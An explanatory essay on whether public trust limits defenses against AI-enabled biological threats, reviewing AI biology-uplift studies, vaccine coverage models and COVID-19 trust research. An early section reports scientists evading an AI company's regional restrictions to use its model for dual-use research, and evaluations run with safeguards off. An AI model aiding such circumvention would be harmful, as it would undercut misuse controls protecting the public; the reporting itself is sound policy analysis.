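# Public trust and legitimacy as bottlenecks for defenses against AI-enabled biological threats

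## Why does defense against AI-enabled biological threats depend on public trust?

An AI-enabled biological threat is a harmful pathogen or toxin whose design, production or use AI made easier. Governments expect to meet such threats largely with the tools they already have for natural epidemics: disease surveillance, protective equipment and, above all, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests). Most of these tools protect people only if people use them. Very few people can check for themselves whether a new vaccine is safe or an outbreak is as dangerous as officials say, so they have to trust someone else's judgment. During COVID-19 many did not, including in countries with more vaccine than they could use. A lack of public trust, rather than biology or manufacturing, may therefore limit what the next defense can achieve.

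### What AI adds to the threat

AI can raise biological risk in two ways. General-purpose chatbots can help people with little training find information, plan experiments and troubleshoot them, so more people could attempt something harmful. Specialized models trained on protein or DNA sequences can change what a capable group could make by helping people who already have some skill design biological molecules and, more recently, whole genomes.

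The evidence on whether chatbots help novices is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the early experiments, in which people with a chatbot did little or no better than people with only the internet. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a chatbot were about four times as accurate as those with internet access alone. But in a randomized trial with 153 participants, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete hands-on laboratory tasks, although novices who used them got somewhat further through the tasks. Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital work. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which such trials understate the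 risk because tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than most biologists suppose.

The chatbots in that trial are more than a year old, and a newer model has since scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. The leading model scored 43.8% when the test came out in 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of OpenAI's newest flagship model, gives a score of about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio tested a version with some safeguards switched off and left refused questions out of the score, so the result measures what the model can answer, not what an ordinary user can get out of it. SecureBio also found no distinct step up from earlier models, as some biology scores rose and others fell. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefense for about fifteen years,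 discusses the gap between such scores and estimates of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

The companies that build the models have meanwhile stopped giving assurances. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI did so in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry while admitting that it had no definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept the rating a year later, and the company applied it again in November to both GPT-6.2 models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's tests placed its 2025 models well below the level at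 which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company can no longer say so of its current models, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). These accounts mean that nobody can now show that the models are safe without safeguards, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are dangerous.

The same document describes five cases in which scientists evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could support weapons as well as medicine. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want these models and will go to some trouble to get them. It does not assert that the scientists meant harm, or treat the cases as a sign that an AI-assisted attack is close.

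A Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to create a synthetic virus not seen in nature (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Chan and colleagues describe AI-written genomes that yielded sixteen viable bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone has used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and shown that it works. Inventing a threat from scratch also still seems hard. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw new ideas for biological threats out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and they concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything novel (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

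As of late 2026, AI gives real and growing help with known biology, but there is little sign yet of chatbots producing superviruses. National security experts are still worried. In a survey of more than 100 of them that Bettelheim and Owens report, 70% thought that AI already makes the development of a bioweapon meaningfully more likely or will within two to three years. Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses jump between species, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He argues that moderately skilled people can now use AI to change the properties of existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones, and that they still need the biology supply chain to make anything. The main defense is therefore the ability to counter pandemics of viruses that scientists already know. If he is right, how people behaved in past epidemics and vaccination campaigns is good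 evidence of how they would behave in a pandemic caused by an AI-modified virus. If AI produces something much stranger or more lethal, past behavior becomes a less certain guide.

### Where each layer of defense needs consent

No single measure stops every attack, so planners combine several. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), written for the training organization BlueDot Impact, names four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the Harvard Kennedy School, lists five: prevention, detection, attribution (finding out who did it), readiness and response, and resilience. For public trust, the points at which someone has to agree to something matter more than how the layers are labeled.

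Delay means keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach for as long as possible. AI companies restrict what their models will answer, and firms that sell made-to-order DNA check the orders. The general public has little to do with these measures. Scientists have to accept vetting and refused questions, companies have to give up some sales, and legislators have to be willing to compel companies that refuse to comply. Anthropic concluded from its cases that an automatic filter cannot reliably tell good intent from bad in advanced biology, and it would offer the strongest capabilities only to users it has vetted.

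Few people expect delay to work indefinitely. Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would forestall biological threats. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) tested three leading prediction tools on thirteen well-known pairings of a viral protein with a human receptor and found that the tools missed between about 30% and 50% of the pairings. The paper argues that software of this quality cannot be relied on to stop a harmful design, and that effort should go into responding faster than a pathogen can spread. Defense would then depend less on the cooperation of a few thousand specialists and more on the cooperation of nearly everyone.

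Some ways of detecting pathogens require almost nothing of the public. A city can sample its sewage as long as it keeps funding a system that finds nothing of note in most years. Other methods depend on people's cooperation. Volunteers have to give nasal swabs, patients with a cough have to agree to a test, and those who test positive have to name their contacts, which they may not do if they expect trouble with an employer or the police. Then somebody has to act on the warning. An official who restricts travel because of a laboratory signal, before anybody looks ill, is asking the public to accept restrictions for a danger it cannot see.

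Physical protection, the "withstand" layer, includes respirators, air cleaners and shelters, which are meant to keep people alive and working until a drug or vaccine arrives. Respirators work only while people wear them, so people have to keep them on through whole shifts, for weeks. Nurses and power-plant operators also have to trust the equipment enough to come to work. Air cleaners, once installed, protect the people in a building whatever they think of the government, which specialists call passive defense. Somebody still has to pay for this protection, usually before an emergency has shown the need for it.

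Medical countermeasures require the most public trust. People have to let a stranger inject them, or their children, with a product that did not exist a few months earlier. Some have to volunteer for trials before anyone knows whether the product works. Governments and funders have adopted a plan to shorten development further. *The 100 Days Mission*, from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, sets the goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and manufacture at scale within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days. G7 and G20 leaders have embraced the goal, and modelers working for CEPI estimate that meeting it in 2020 would have saved millions of lives.

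The 100 days in that plan end when a regulator can authorize the vaccine. Everyone else starts deciding whether to accept it only after that. The speed may also affect their decisions, since people are likely to wonder what the makers skipped to finish so quickly.

Public trust before an attack may also help deter one. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered defense, and part of the case for one is that a visible ability to respond quickly may deter an attacker. That depends on what the attacker expects, and a state or group that sees a population refuse vaccines in peacetime has less reason to think an attack would fail.

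### What "trust" means here

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on an institution or on other people without being able to check for themselves. An institution is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. People can trust an agency that is hiding its safety data and distrust one that publishes everything, so a rise in trust is not always good. Better communication may help an honest agency that lacks trust, but it makes matters worse if the agency is hiding something.

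Legitimacy is the accepted right of an authority to decide and to be obeyed, even by people who dislike the decision. It differs from trust, and a vaccination register can't show which of the two led someone to get vaccinated. A nurse might believe a new vaccine is safe and take it in the first week. If her state then makes vaccination a condition of employment, she might think it has no right to do so, sign a petition and vote for a candidate who promises to abolish the health department's emergency powers. Her colleague might suspect that the trials were too short but get vaccinated anyway because he thinks an elected government may require it in an epidemic.

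The register measures uptake, the share of people offered a countermeasure who take it. Adherence is the share of people starting a measure who keep to it as advised. Someone who accepts a two-month course of preventive antibiotics and stops after ten days counts toward uptake but not adherence. The difference hardly matters for a single injection, but for pills, respirators and home isolation, adherence can largely determine how well they work, and it is much harder to measure than uptake.

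Neither number measures trust directly. Vaccine hesitancy, meaning delay or refusal of an available vaccine, often comes from distrust, but people may also put off vaccination because the clinic is two hours away or because a day of fever would cost them a day's pay. These people have formally been offered a vaccine, but much of the later dispute about access is over whether that counts as a real offer.

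Different measures depend on trust in different people. Trust in government matters most when an authority gives orders, closes places or promises to compensate people for the resulting losses. Trust in experts affects whether people believe a product is safe, and many people who would not believe a health minister will believe their own doctor. Trust in other people affects measures that work only if most people take part. For example, wearing a mask on a crowded train makes more sense to someone who expects the other passengers to do the same.

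Trust in companies has usually meant trust in vaccine makers. With AI-enabled threats, it also means trust in AI companies, because the companies that sell the models also supply much of the evidence about what those models can do. Kaelber notes that people have interpreted warnings from inside the industry as everything from humility to "a hoax or marketing stunt." People who think the threat is marketing are unlikely to accept a remedy for it.

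### The bottleneck claim, in two forms

If public trust is the bottleneck in defending against AI-enabled biological threats, improving other parts of the defense will gain little unless trust improves too. This is a stronger claim than the widely accepted one that trust matters.

The share of a population that a vaccine can cover is limited by the share for whom there are doses or the share willing to take one, whichever is smaller. Suppose that half of the population is willing. While there are doses for only 20%, willing people use them all, so persuading the doubters would not increase the total number of people protected. It might still affect who is protected, which could matter if the doubters include nurses, for example. Once there are doses for 90%, coverage stops at 50%. More doses would then add nothing, while persuasion could add up to 40 percentage points. The bottleneck can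 therefore move from supply to willingness during an epidemic even if nobody's opinion changes.

While doses are scarce, refusal has little effect on how many people are vaccinated. Trust therefore matters sooner when AI or better factories shorten the wait for doses. A poor country that is among the last to receive vaccine may have no trust bottleneck while it waits.

The demand form of the claim is that a countermeasure is available, but people refuse it or give it up too early. This holds only if refusal is what limits protection and distrust is what causes the refusal. Doses may instead be too scarce for refusal to matter, or people may stay away because of cost, distance or indifference. Refusal may also depend on the severity of the threat, since people who turn down a vaccine against a disease that kills one in 500 might accept one against a disease that kills one in five.

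The political version of the claim is that distrust leaves governments without the power or the will to act. A legislature may strip health officials of emergency powers, a court may strike down an order, or a finance ministry may cancel a vaccine contract that has become an embarrassment. Often a minister who remembers the last round of protests will decide against a quarantine even though nobody has forbidden it. These outcomes depend more on legitimacy than on trust in any product.

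The political form can be true even where the demand form is false. If 80% of a population would gladly take a vaccine, but an organized minority has persuaded the government to stop funding the technology behind it, surveys will show high willingness even though nobody can get a dose. Uptake figures are therefore evidence about the demand form but almost none about the political form. The evidence for the political form is in laws, rulings and budgets.

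### How a technical plan can leave the problem out

Technical studies of biodefense often treat human behavior as fixed, sometimes explicitly. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, is the clearest example. It examines whether physical equipment could get the United States through a biological catastrophe until drugs or vaccines arrived. Its three scenarios involve a lethal pathogen that spreads very fast, one that infects much of the population before anybody shows symptoms, and one that multiplies and persists in the environment. The study combines these near-worst-case pathogens with a near-best-case society, assuming "bureaucratic swiftness and wide public compliance."

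Patel and colleagues judged respirators, air cleaners and shelters independently of how people and organizations behave, and found that such defenses are plausible and within the means of a single government. This approach makes sense because if the defenses could not protect a perfectly cooperative country, there would be no point in worrying about an uncooperative one.

But the finding is an upper limit on protection, because it assumes that officials buy the equipment in time, vital workers come in and wear it, and the rest of the population cooperates. The study was not designed to estimate how much less protection a real country would get. The shortfall may also differ by type of equipment. A respirator protects its owner only while it is worn, whereas an air cleaner in the ceiling keeps running, so two defenses that look equally good under full compliance may differ greatly in the protection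 they give without it.

Plans that rely on speed raise the same question. Feldman and Feldman want a system that can design, validate, manufacture and deploy countermeasures "at machine timescales," and they call for rapid experiments, adaptable factories and regulation that keeps pace. Those investments could bring a good vaccine to every pharmacy within weeks. People would still have to decide whether to take it, with less time to think and a shorter safety record than for any earlier vaccine.

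## How much protection is lost when people decline a fast vaccine?

A vaccine can stop an outbreak, or it can protect the people who take it while the outbreak continues. To stop an outbreak, a campaign has to vaccinate a threshold share of the population, and if it ends a few percentage points short, the outbreak can keep growing. Direct protection falls roughly in proportion to the number of people who refuse, because it doesn't depend on reaching a threshold.

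### The coverage needed to stop an outbreak

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. R depends on how people live as well as on the pathogen, so closing schools lowers it and crowded housing raises it. An outbreak grows while each case leads to more than one new case on average, and shrinks when that number falls below one.

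Suppose a share *c* of the population takes a vaccine with efficacy *e* against infection. A share *c × e* is then immune, and a case that would have infected R people infects only R × (1 − *c × e*). Setting this equal to one and solving for *c* gives the coverage needed:

coverage = (1 − 1/R) / efficacy

With R = 3 and 90% efficacy, 74% of the population has to take the vaccine to stop the outbreak, so up to 26% can go unvaccinated. With R = 6 and the same efficacy, 93% has to take it and only 7% can go unvaccinated. With R = 6 and 70% efficacy, the formula gives 119%, which means the vaccine can slow the outbreak but not stop it. The country would then also need masks, closures or cleaner air, even if nobody refused the vaccine. A country facing the very fast-spreading pathogen in RAND's scenarios could tolerate little or no refusal.

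These percentages refer to the whole population, including children, whereas opinion surveys usually ask only adults. If 22% of a population is too young for the first doses, 95% of the rest must be vaccinated to cover 74% of the population. Coverage may therefore fall well short of that level even if 80% of adults in a poll say they would accept the vaccine.

### How speed and acceptance trade off

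Through direct protection alone, a vaccine prevents a share of all infections roughly equal to the share still to come when it arrives, times uptake, times efficacy. The values below are illustrative and assume that everyone willing gets the vaccine at once.

| | Infections still to come | Uptake | Efficacy | Infections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early vaccine | 90% | 50% | 90% | 40.5% |
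| Later vaccine | 55% | 80% | 90% | 39.6% |

The two vaccines prevent about the same number of infections. The early one arrives with far more of the epidemic still ahead, but fewer people take it, which roughly cancels that advantage. If its uptake fell below 49%, it would prevent fewer infections than the later one.

The product leaves out indirect protection, which favors the vaccine with higher uptake. At R = 3, an outbreak stops growing once two-thirds of people are immune. The later vaccine makes 72% immune, so the outbreak shrinks and many refusers escape infection too, while the early vaccine makes only 45% immune, so the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. But uptake of an early vaccine may rise above 50%, because some people who decline in the first month are waiting to see how it affects others and may still take it in time to benefit.

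### When refusal is the limit

Refusal is the binding limit on vaccination in a given place and week if an extra delivery of doses would go unused and an extra willing person would get a dose promptly. The second condition matters because doses can also go unused for lack of refrigerators or nurses.

The United States met both conditions in the spring of 2021. For months, demand had far exceeded supply. On April 20, a day after every state had opened vaccination to all adults, *Supply vs Demand* (2021), by the health policy organization KFF, predicted that supply would exceed demand within two to four weeks. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *US will run out of enthusiastic vaccine recipients soon, KFF predicts*, about 61% of adults, or 157 million people, had taken the vaccine or wanted it as soon as possible. At 1.7 million doses a day, the country would reach the last of them by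 about May 5. That group had grown from 55% in a month, mostly because people who had been waiting decided to get vaccinated. Wilson (2021) reported in *U.S. COVID-19 Vaccinations Slow Amid Lack of Demand* that by May 10 the rollout had slowed sharply because too few people wanted the vaccine.

Much of the world was still short of doses in 2021. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set a target of 40% coverage by the end of that year, and COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing program, had set a target of 20%. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failure to meet these targets to vaccine shortfalls. The shortage had eased by January 2022, when COVAX had 436 million doses to allocate and low-income countries asked for only 100 million (*COVAX vaccine supply outstrips demand for first time*, The Jakarta Post, 2022). Gavi's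 *Accelerating COVID-19 Vaccine Deployment* also describes global supply as no longer "a binding constraint," at a time when 11% of people in low-income countries had been vaccinated, compared with 73% in high-income countries.

Public health officials blamed those 336 million unclaimed doses on hesitancy, gaps in the cold chain (the refrigerated transport and storage that vaccines need), and a lack of money for distribution. The doses therefore can't all be counted as refusals. A willing person in a district without a working freezer could not get a dose, so the test's second condition failed. Delivery limited vaccination separately from supply and willingness.

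Models that vary these limits one at a time give some idea of how much each one matters. *Clinical outcomes and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccination in South Africa* (Reddy, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2021) simulated 360 days of a fairly slow epidemic. With doses for 67% of the population and 150,000 vaccinations a day, 14,700 people died, against 89,300 with no vaccine. Doubling the daily pace cut deaths by 7,500, to 7,200. Raising acceptance from 50% to 90% at the original pace had a similar effect, increasing the deaths averted by 8,100, from 71,100 to 79,200. Supply limited the gain from higher acceptance, since acceptance above 67% could not add to coverage.

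Delay also matters most in a model of the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro by Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues (2022), *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*. Starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster would have averted an estimated 31,657 deaths, or 45% of the modeled deaths after vaccination began. When refusal held coverage to 70% instead of the 80% target, the harm came later. If the campaign was also slow, new cases fell to about 519 a day in February 2022, then rose to about 1,188 by mid-May (range 313 to 2,492).

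### Clusters of refusal and the people around them

The coverage formula assumes that people mix at random. Refusers, however, often share a neighborhood, a religion or a family. Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, worked out what such clustering does to the threshold. Their index of clustering, *h*, is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when vaccinated and unvaccinated people never meet. For a perfect vaccine, the coverage needed becomes:

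coverage = (1 − 1/R) / (1 − *h*)

If R = 3 and 80% of people have accepted a perfect vaccine, then with random mixing 20% of an infected person's contacts are unvaccinated. Each case infects 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 others, and the outbreak dies out. If instead 36% of an unvaccinated person's contacts are also unvaccinated (*h* = 0.2), each case among the refusers infects 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 others, and the outbreak grows at the same national coverage. The coverage needed to stop the outbreak rises from 67% to 83%. Once *h* reaches 1/R, which is one-third here, only vaccinating everybody would be enough.

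It is harder to establish how strongly refusers cluster in real life. *Assessing Vaccination Sentiments with Online Social Media* (2011) based its estimate on Twitter, where users who had the same opinion of vaccines tended to be connected. In simulations of influenza on a recorded network of human contacts, clustering that strong could make an outbreak infecting more than 5% of the population over ten times as likely at the same vaccination rate. But people who agree on Twitter may never come near each other in person, so the clustering in real life could be quite different.

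Clustering of unvaccinated people matters most when a vaccination campaign has nearly succeeded. *Propagation of epidemics in a polarized society* (2022) compared simulations with and without clustering and found the largest differences when R was low and vaccine coverage and efficacy were high. An official who sees 85% coverage nationally may therefore need to know whether the other 15% are scattered or live in the same few towns.

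Refusal also harms people who took the vaccine, because no real vaccine is perfect. In an example from Hiraoka and colleagues with R = 3, 80% coverage and 75% efficacy, between 13% and 24% of the population catches the disease, depending on how strongly vaccinated and unvaccinated people cluster among themselves (*h*). The worst result comes at an *h* of about 0.62. Above that, the two groups meet so rarely that the separation starts to protect the vaccinated.

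*Impact of immune evasion, waning and boosting on dynamics of population mixing* (Fisman, Amoako and colleagues, 2024) models a population in which 80% of people take a vaccine with only 40% efficacy against infection. Over ten simulated years, vaccinated people caught the virus from unvaccinated people about twice as often as the unvaccinated share of their contacts would predict. The journal later published a correction (2025) that fixed a definition and noted undeclared competing interests but upheld the overall results. *Germany's fourth COVID-19 wave was mainly driven by the unvaccinated* reports that the unvaccinated minority caused most new cases unless efficacy against infection was below 22% on optimistic assumptions, or 41% on pessimistic ones.

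### A forecast for three hesitant countries

The best-known attempt to estimate deaths from vaccine refusal comes from modelers at Imperial College London. *Modelling the impact of vaccine hesitancy* (Olivera Mesa, Hogan and colleagues, 2022) used a February 2021 survey that asked people in ten European countries whether they would definitely get a COVID-19 vaccine if they could have it the following week. The modelers converted each answer into a probability of vaccination, from 98% for "strongly agree" down to 2% for "strongly disagree," and compared the resulting coverage with an ideal in which 95% of people aged 15 and over took the vaccine. Doses arrived at the same rate in both scenarios, so supply could not account for the difference in deaths.

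The result depends on what governments do. In the first set of simulations, they lift restrictions in ten steps, on a schedule that would be safe with ideal uptake, and keep to it despite lower uptake. With a vaccine 94% effective against infection, deaths over two years are 1.2 times the number expected with ideal uptake in the United Kingdom, 5.0 times in Germany and 6.6 times in France. The study's headline figure, mortality up to 7.6 times higher, is the top of the range for France.

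Those ratios are large partly because the ideal scenario has so few deaths. In absolute terms, hesitancy causes 532 more deaths per million over the two years in the team's illustrative country, or about 32,000 in a population of 60 million. These include deaths among vaccinated people, which rise by 9.4% with the better vaccine and by 27.2% with one that is 63% effective.

In the second set, governments keep enough restrictions to prevent further epidemics. With ideal uptake and the better vaccine, they can lift all restrictions by the end of 2021. With hesitancy, they have to hold R below 2.05 instead of letting it return to 3, a difference Olivera Mesa and colleagues compare to the effect of closing schools and universities or limiting contact between households. By the coverage formula, an R of 2.05 corresponds to vaccinating about 54% of the whole population, while lifting all restrictions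 would require 71%. Vaccinating children as well would raise the permissible R to about 2.5, because children in willing families would make up for some unwilling adults.

A real government would probably fall somewhere between the two, reimposing some measures as hospitals filled, so the sevenfold figure is better read as an estimate of the effect of ignoring low uptake than as a forecast. The model also assumes that attitudes stay as they were in February 2021, though they were already changing then, and that vaccine immunity never fades. It leaves out clustering of refusers, which would concentrate outbreaks among them.

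### Uptake in the 100 Days Mission model

The case for faster vaccines rests heavily on an estimate in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024). The study simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting on April 20, 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published, and found that this would have averted a further 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. This total is often wrongly described as covering only the first year of the pandemic. CEPI funded the work, though the team states that it had full freedom in designing the study.

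Barnsley and colleagues gave each country the vaccination campaign it actually had, moved forward by 232 days, and did not model refusal separately. Their estimate therefore includes the shortages and refusals of 2021, but it is also based on how willing people were to be vaccinated that year. The people who accepted those vaccines had lived through most of a year of the pandemic and could read the results of large trials, neither of which would have been true in April 2020.

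How much lower uptake would reduce the gain of 8.33 million deaths averted depends on whether people delay vaccination or refuse it for good. A rough calculation can treat deaths averted as proportional to uptake. If a fifth of the eventual takers held back in April 2020 but got vaccinated when they did in reality, the gain would shrink by a fifth, to about 6.7 million. If they never got vaccinated, a fifth of the real campaign's protection would be lost too. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that the real campaign prevented almost 20 million deaths, so the fast campaign would have averted about 28 million in total without these refusals. Losing a fifth of that, or 5.7 million, would reduce the net gain over what actually happened to about 2.7 million. If roughly 30% of takers never got vaccinated, the fast vaccine would save no more lives than the slower one did.

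This calculation leaves out indirect protection, which accounted for about a fifth of the deaths averted in the first year of real vaccination, so the loss could be larger. It also leaves out scarcity, which would make the loss smaller. Of the 8.33 million averted deaths, 4.80 million are in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had too few doses in 2021, and only 1.33 million are in high-income countries.

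Changing other assumptions shifts the total by similar amounts. Adding investment in manufacturing and health systems raises it to 11.01 million, an increase about as large as the drop if one in ten of the people who took the vaccine had refused it permanently. If governments had lifted restrictions sooner because vaccines arrived early, the total would have been as low as 5.76 million, but countries would have had an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions.

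Uptake may plausibly be lower for a vaccine that arrives early, because fewer people have seen the disease do harm. *Evaluating vaccination timing, hesitancy and effectiveness to prevent future outbreaks* (Tanwar, Kumawat and colleagues, 2024) offers weak support from India. Using a model fitted to case numbers, it estimated that the rate at which willing people became hesitant was 45% higher when cases were falling in 2021 than during the preceding surge. However, the range around the estimate for the later period easily includes the earlier estimate. The same model also has hesitant people becoming willing about ten times faster in the later period, which points the other way.

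### What vaccine experts expect

Specialists disagree about whether the Mission can meet its deadline. In late 2023, Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues surveyed 85 experts in vaccines and public health (*Pandemic preparedness and response*, 2025). Of these, 46% were skeptical that it would reach its goals and 34% believed it would. Among experts from richer countries, 58% expected it to fail, compared with 19% of those from low- and middle-income countries.

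Skeptics feared that breaking a publicly announced 100-day promise would further weaken public trust. Respondents wanted the Mission explained to the public cautiously and in plain language. They also asked for money to address hesitancy and misinformation before an emergency, and for a plan to monitor safety once people start taking the vaccine.

The experts' most concrete concern was that a phase III trial, the large final test of whether a vaccine prevents disease, cannot deliver results within 100 days. They therefore recommended agreeing in advance on a minimum package of clinical data that any vaccine must have before rollout, partly to avoid further loss of trust. One possible substitute for a full trial is an early biological marker, such as an antibody level that reliably predicts protection, but 80 of the 85 respondents thought that finding one within 100 days would be difficult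 or impossible. Without a full trial or such a marker, officials would not know the efficacy figure in the coverage formula, so they could not tell the public how many people needed to take the vaccine.

When asked about obstacles, all 85 experts were concerned about funding, and two-thirds considered it the most critical obstacle. Governance and political will concerned 83 of them. The survey had no questions about engaging the public, and respondents raised their warnings about trust themselves, so these figures may not mean that the experts rank public trust well below money and politics.

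## Did distrust change the course of COVID-19?

On average, places where people trusted one another more had fewer COVID-19 infections and higher vaccination rates. Showing that trust caused these differences is much harder, because such places also tend to be more equal and less corrupt. The clearest evidence that people died because they were unvaccinated comes from the United States, which had enough doses for every adult by the middle of 2021. Over the next fifteen months, more than 200,000 unvaccinated people died there whom the vaccines would probably have saved. Low-income countries had too few doses in 2021 for refusal to matter much.

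### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Before 2020, specialists scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. The best-known scorecard, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first of 195 countries. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such scores, or other conditions that governments can influence, explain how 177 countries fared between January 2020 and September 2021.

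The study's two outcomes were infections per head and the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die. Infections per head show how far the virus spread, while the fatality ratio reflects the population's age and health and the care sick people got. Official counts miss most infections, so both outcomes come from modeled estimates. The team adjusted infection rates for altitude, season, income and population density, among other things, and fatality ratios for age and a list of health risks. It then compared the adjusted figures with 28 characteristics of each country, one at a time.

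Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with either outcome, but trust was linked to infections. Differences in trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation in infection rates between countries, and differences in trust in other people for 16.5%. If these links were causal and every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had an estimated 12.9% fewer infections (range 5.7% to 17.8%). The same calculation for trust in other people gives 40.3% fewer (24.3% to 51.4%). The two estimates were calculated separately and probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

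Trust had no significant link with the fatality ratio, and age accounted for nearly half of that ratio's variation. This makes sense if trust works mainly by changing how people behave before they catch the virus. The link between trust and infections also appears in data that stop in October 2020, before anyone outside a trial could get a vaccine, so vaccine refusal can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear what else trusting populations did differently. In smartphone data, larger drops in people's movements were linked to lower corruption, not higher trust, so staying at home more may not explain the difference.

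Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) later challenged the finding on preparedness in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They found that a 10% higher score on the Index was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first case, and 9.1% fewer by day 300. They argue that well-prepared countries looked bad in earlier studies because they counted their cases properly. This objection is weaker against Bollyky and colleagues, who had also corrected for undercounting, using estimates from the same institute. Public trust in health advice is also one of the Index's many components, so preparedness and trust are not fully separate explanations.

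Differences in wealth between countries could also make trust look more protective than it was. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 59 countries and found that those with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, because much of it reflected the difference between rich and poorer countries.

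### The same question within the United States

Comparing US states removes some of these difficulties, because the states share a national government, a currency and a vaccine supply. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) covered all 50 states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022. After adjustment for age and existing illness, the death rate in Arizona, the worst-hit state, was still almost four times Hawaii's.

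In the average state, about 40% of people said they trusted others. A state where 50% did so, one standard deviation higher, had a death rate 12.9% lower (range 4.6% to 20.4%). This figure happens to match the one from the country study, which was for infections and trust in government.

Other differences between states mattered as much or more. A poverty rate one standard deviation above the mean was associated with 23.3% more deaths, and access to good health care that far above the mean was associated with 18.6% fewer. Poverty, limited education and poor care tend to occur together, and low trust occurs with them to a lesser extent. The team therefore treats them as "a package of traits" and does not estimate how much each contributed. That seems right, and it means the 12.9% does not measure what trust alone would achieve.

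Vaccination itself had a large link with survival, but the estimate is imprecise. In the model, Alabama, which had the least vaccination over the period, would have had 35% fewer deaths (range 1% to 61%) if it had matched Vermont, which had the most.

### Trust and vaccination campaigns in 114 countries

Vaccination is a narrower test than infection rates, which reflect many kinds of behavior. In *Trust in institutions affects vaccination campaign outcomes*, Leblang, Smith and Wesselbaum (2024) studied vaccination in 114 countries. They combined answers to a Gallup survey from 2009 to 2017 into an index of confidence in five institutions: the national government, the courts, the military, banks and the honesty of elections. The index runs from about −3.6 in Peru to 4.7 in Laos. They compared each country's score with the share of its population that had completed a first course of vaccine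 by August 2022.

Each extra point on the index raised the odds of vaccination by 9% to 16%, depending on what else the model included. In a country with average coverage of 53%, that would raise coverage by roughly two to four percentage points. Peru and Laos are more than eight index points apart, so the effect would be substantial across the full range but modest between countries with similar scores.

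If distrust lowered vaccination coverage by making people refuse vaccines, the effect should be easiest to see in rich countries, where anyone willing could get a dose. Leblang and colleagues instead found no significant effect there, and the largest effect in low-income countries, where doses were scarcest. However, Bollyky and colleagues did find a link between trust and coverage when they looked only at upper-middle-income and high-income countries.

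One possible reason for the pattern is that people trust effective governments, which are also better at obtaining vaccines and getting them to clinics. There is some support for this: when Leblang and colleagues added the number of doses each country had received, along with two vaccination policies, the estimated effect of trust fell by about 40%. They also report that trust sped up campaigns, but they measured speed by the doses supplied to a country, because daily figures on doses given were hard to find. That result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people came forward.

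### How much of the link is causal

Bollyky and colleagues state that their country study was not designed to identify causes. It tested each characteristic separately, so the 40.3% figure includes the effects of anything that accompanies trust. Low trust in other people accompanies income inequality and corruption in particular. Someone in a poor district of an unequal city may have good reason to distrust strangers, and may also live in a crowded home and have a job that can't be done from home. Those conditions would spread the virus whatever people believed. Inequality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since corruption had a significant link with infections across countries and inequality did not.

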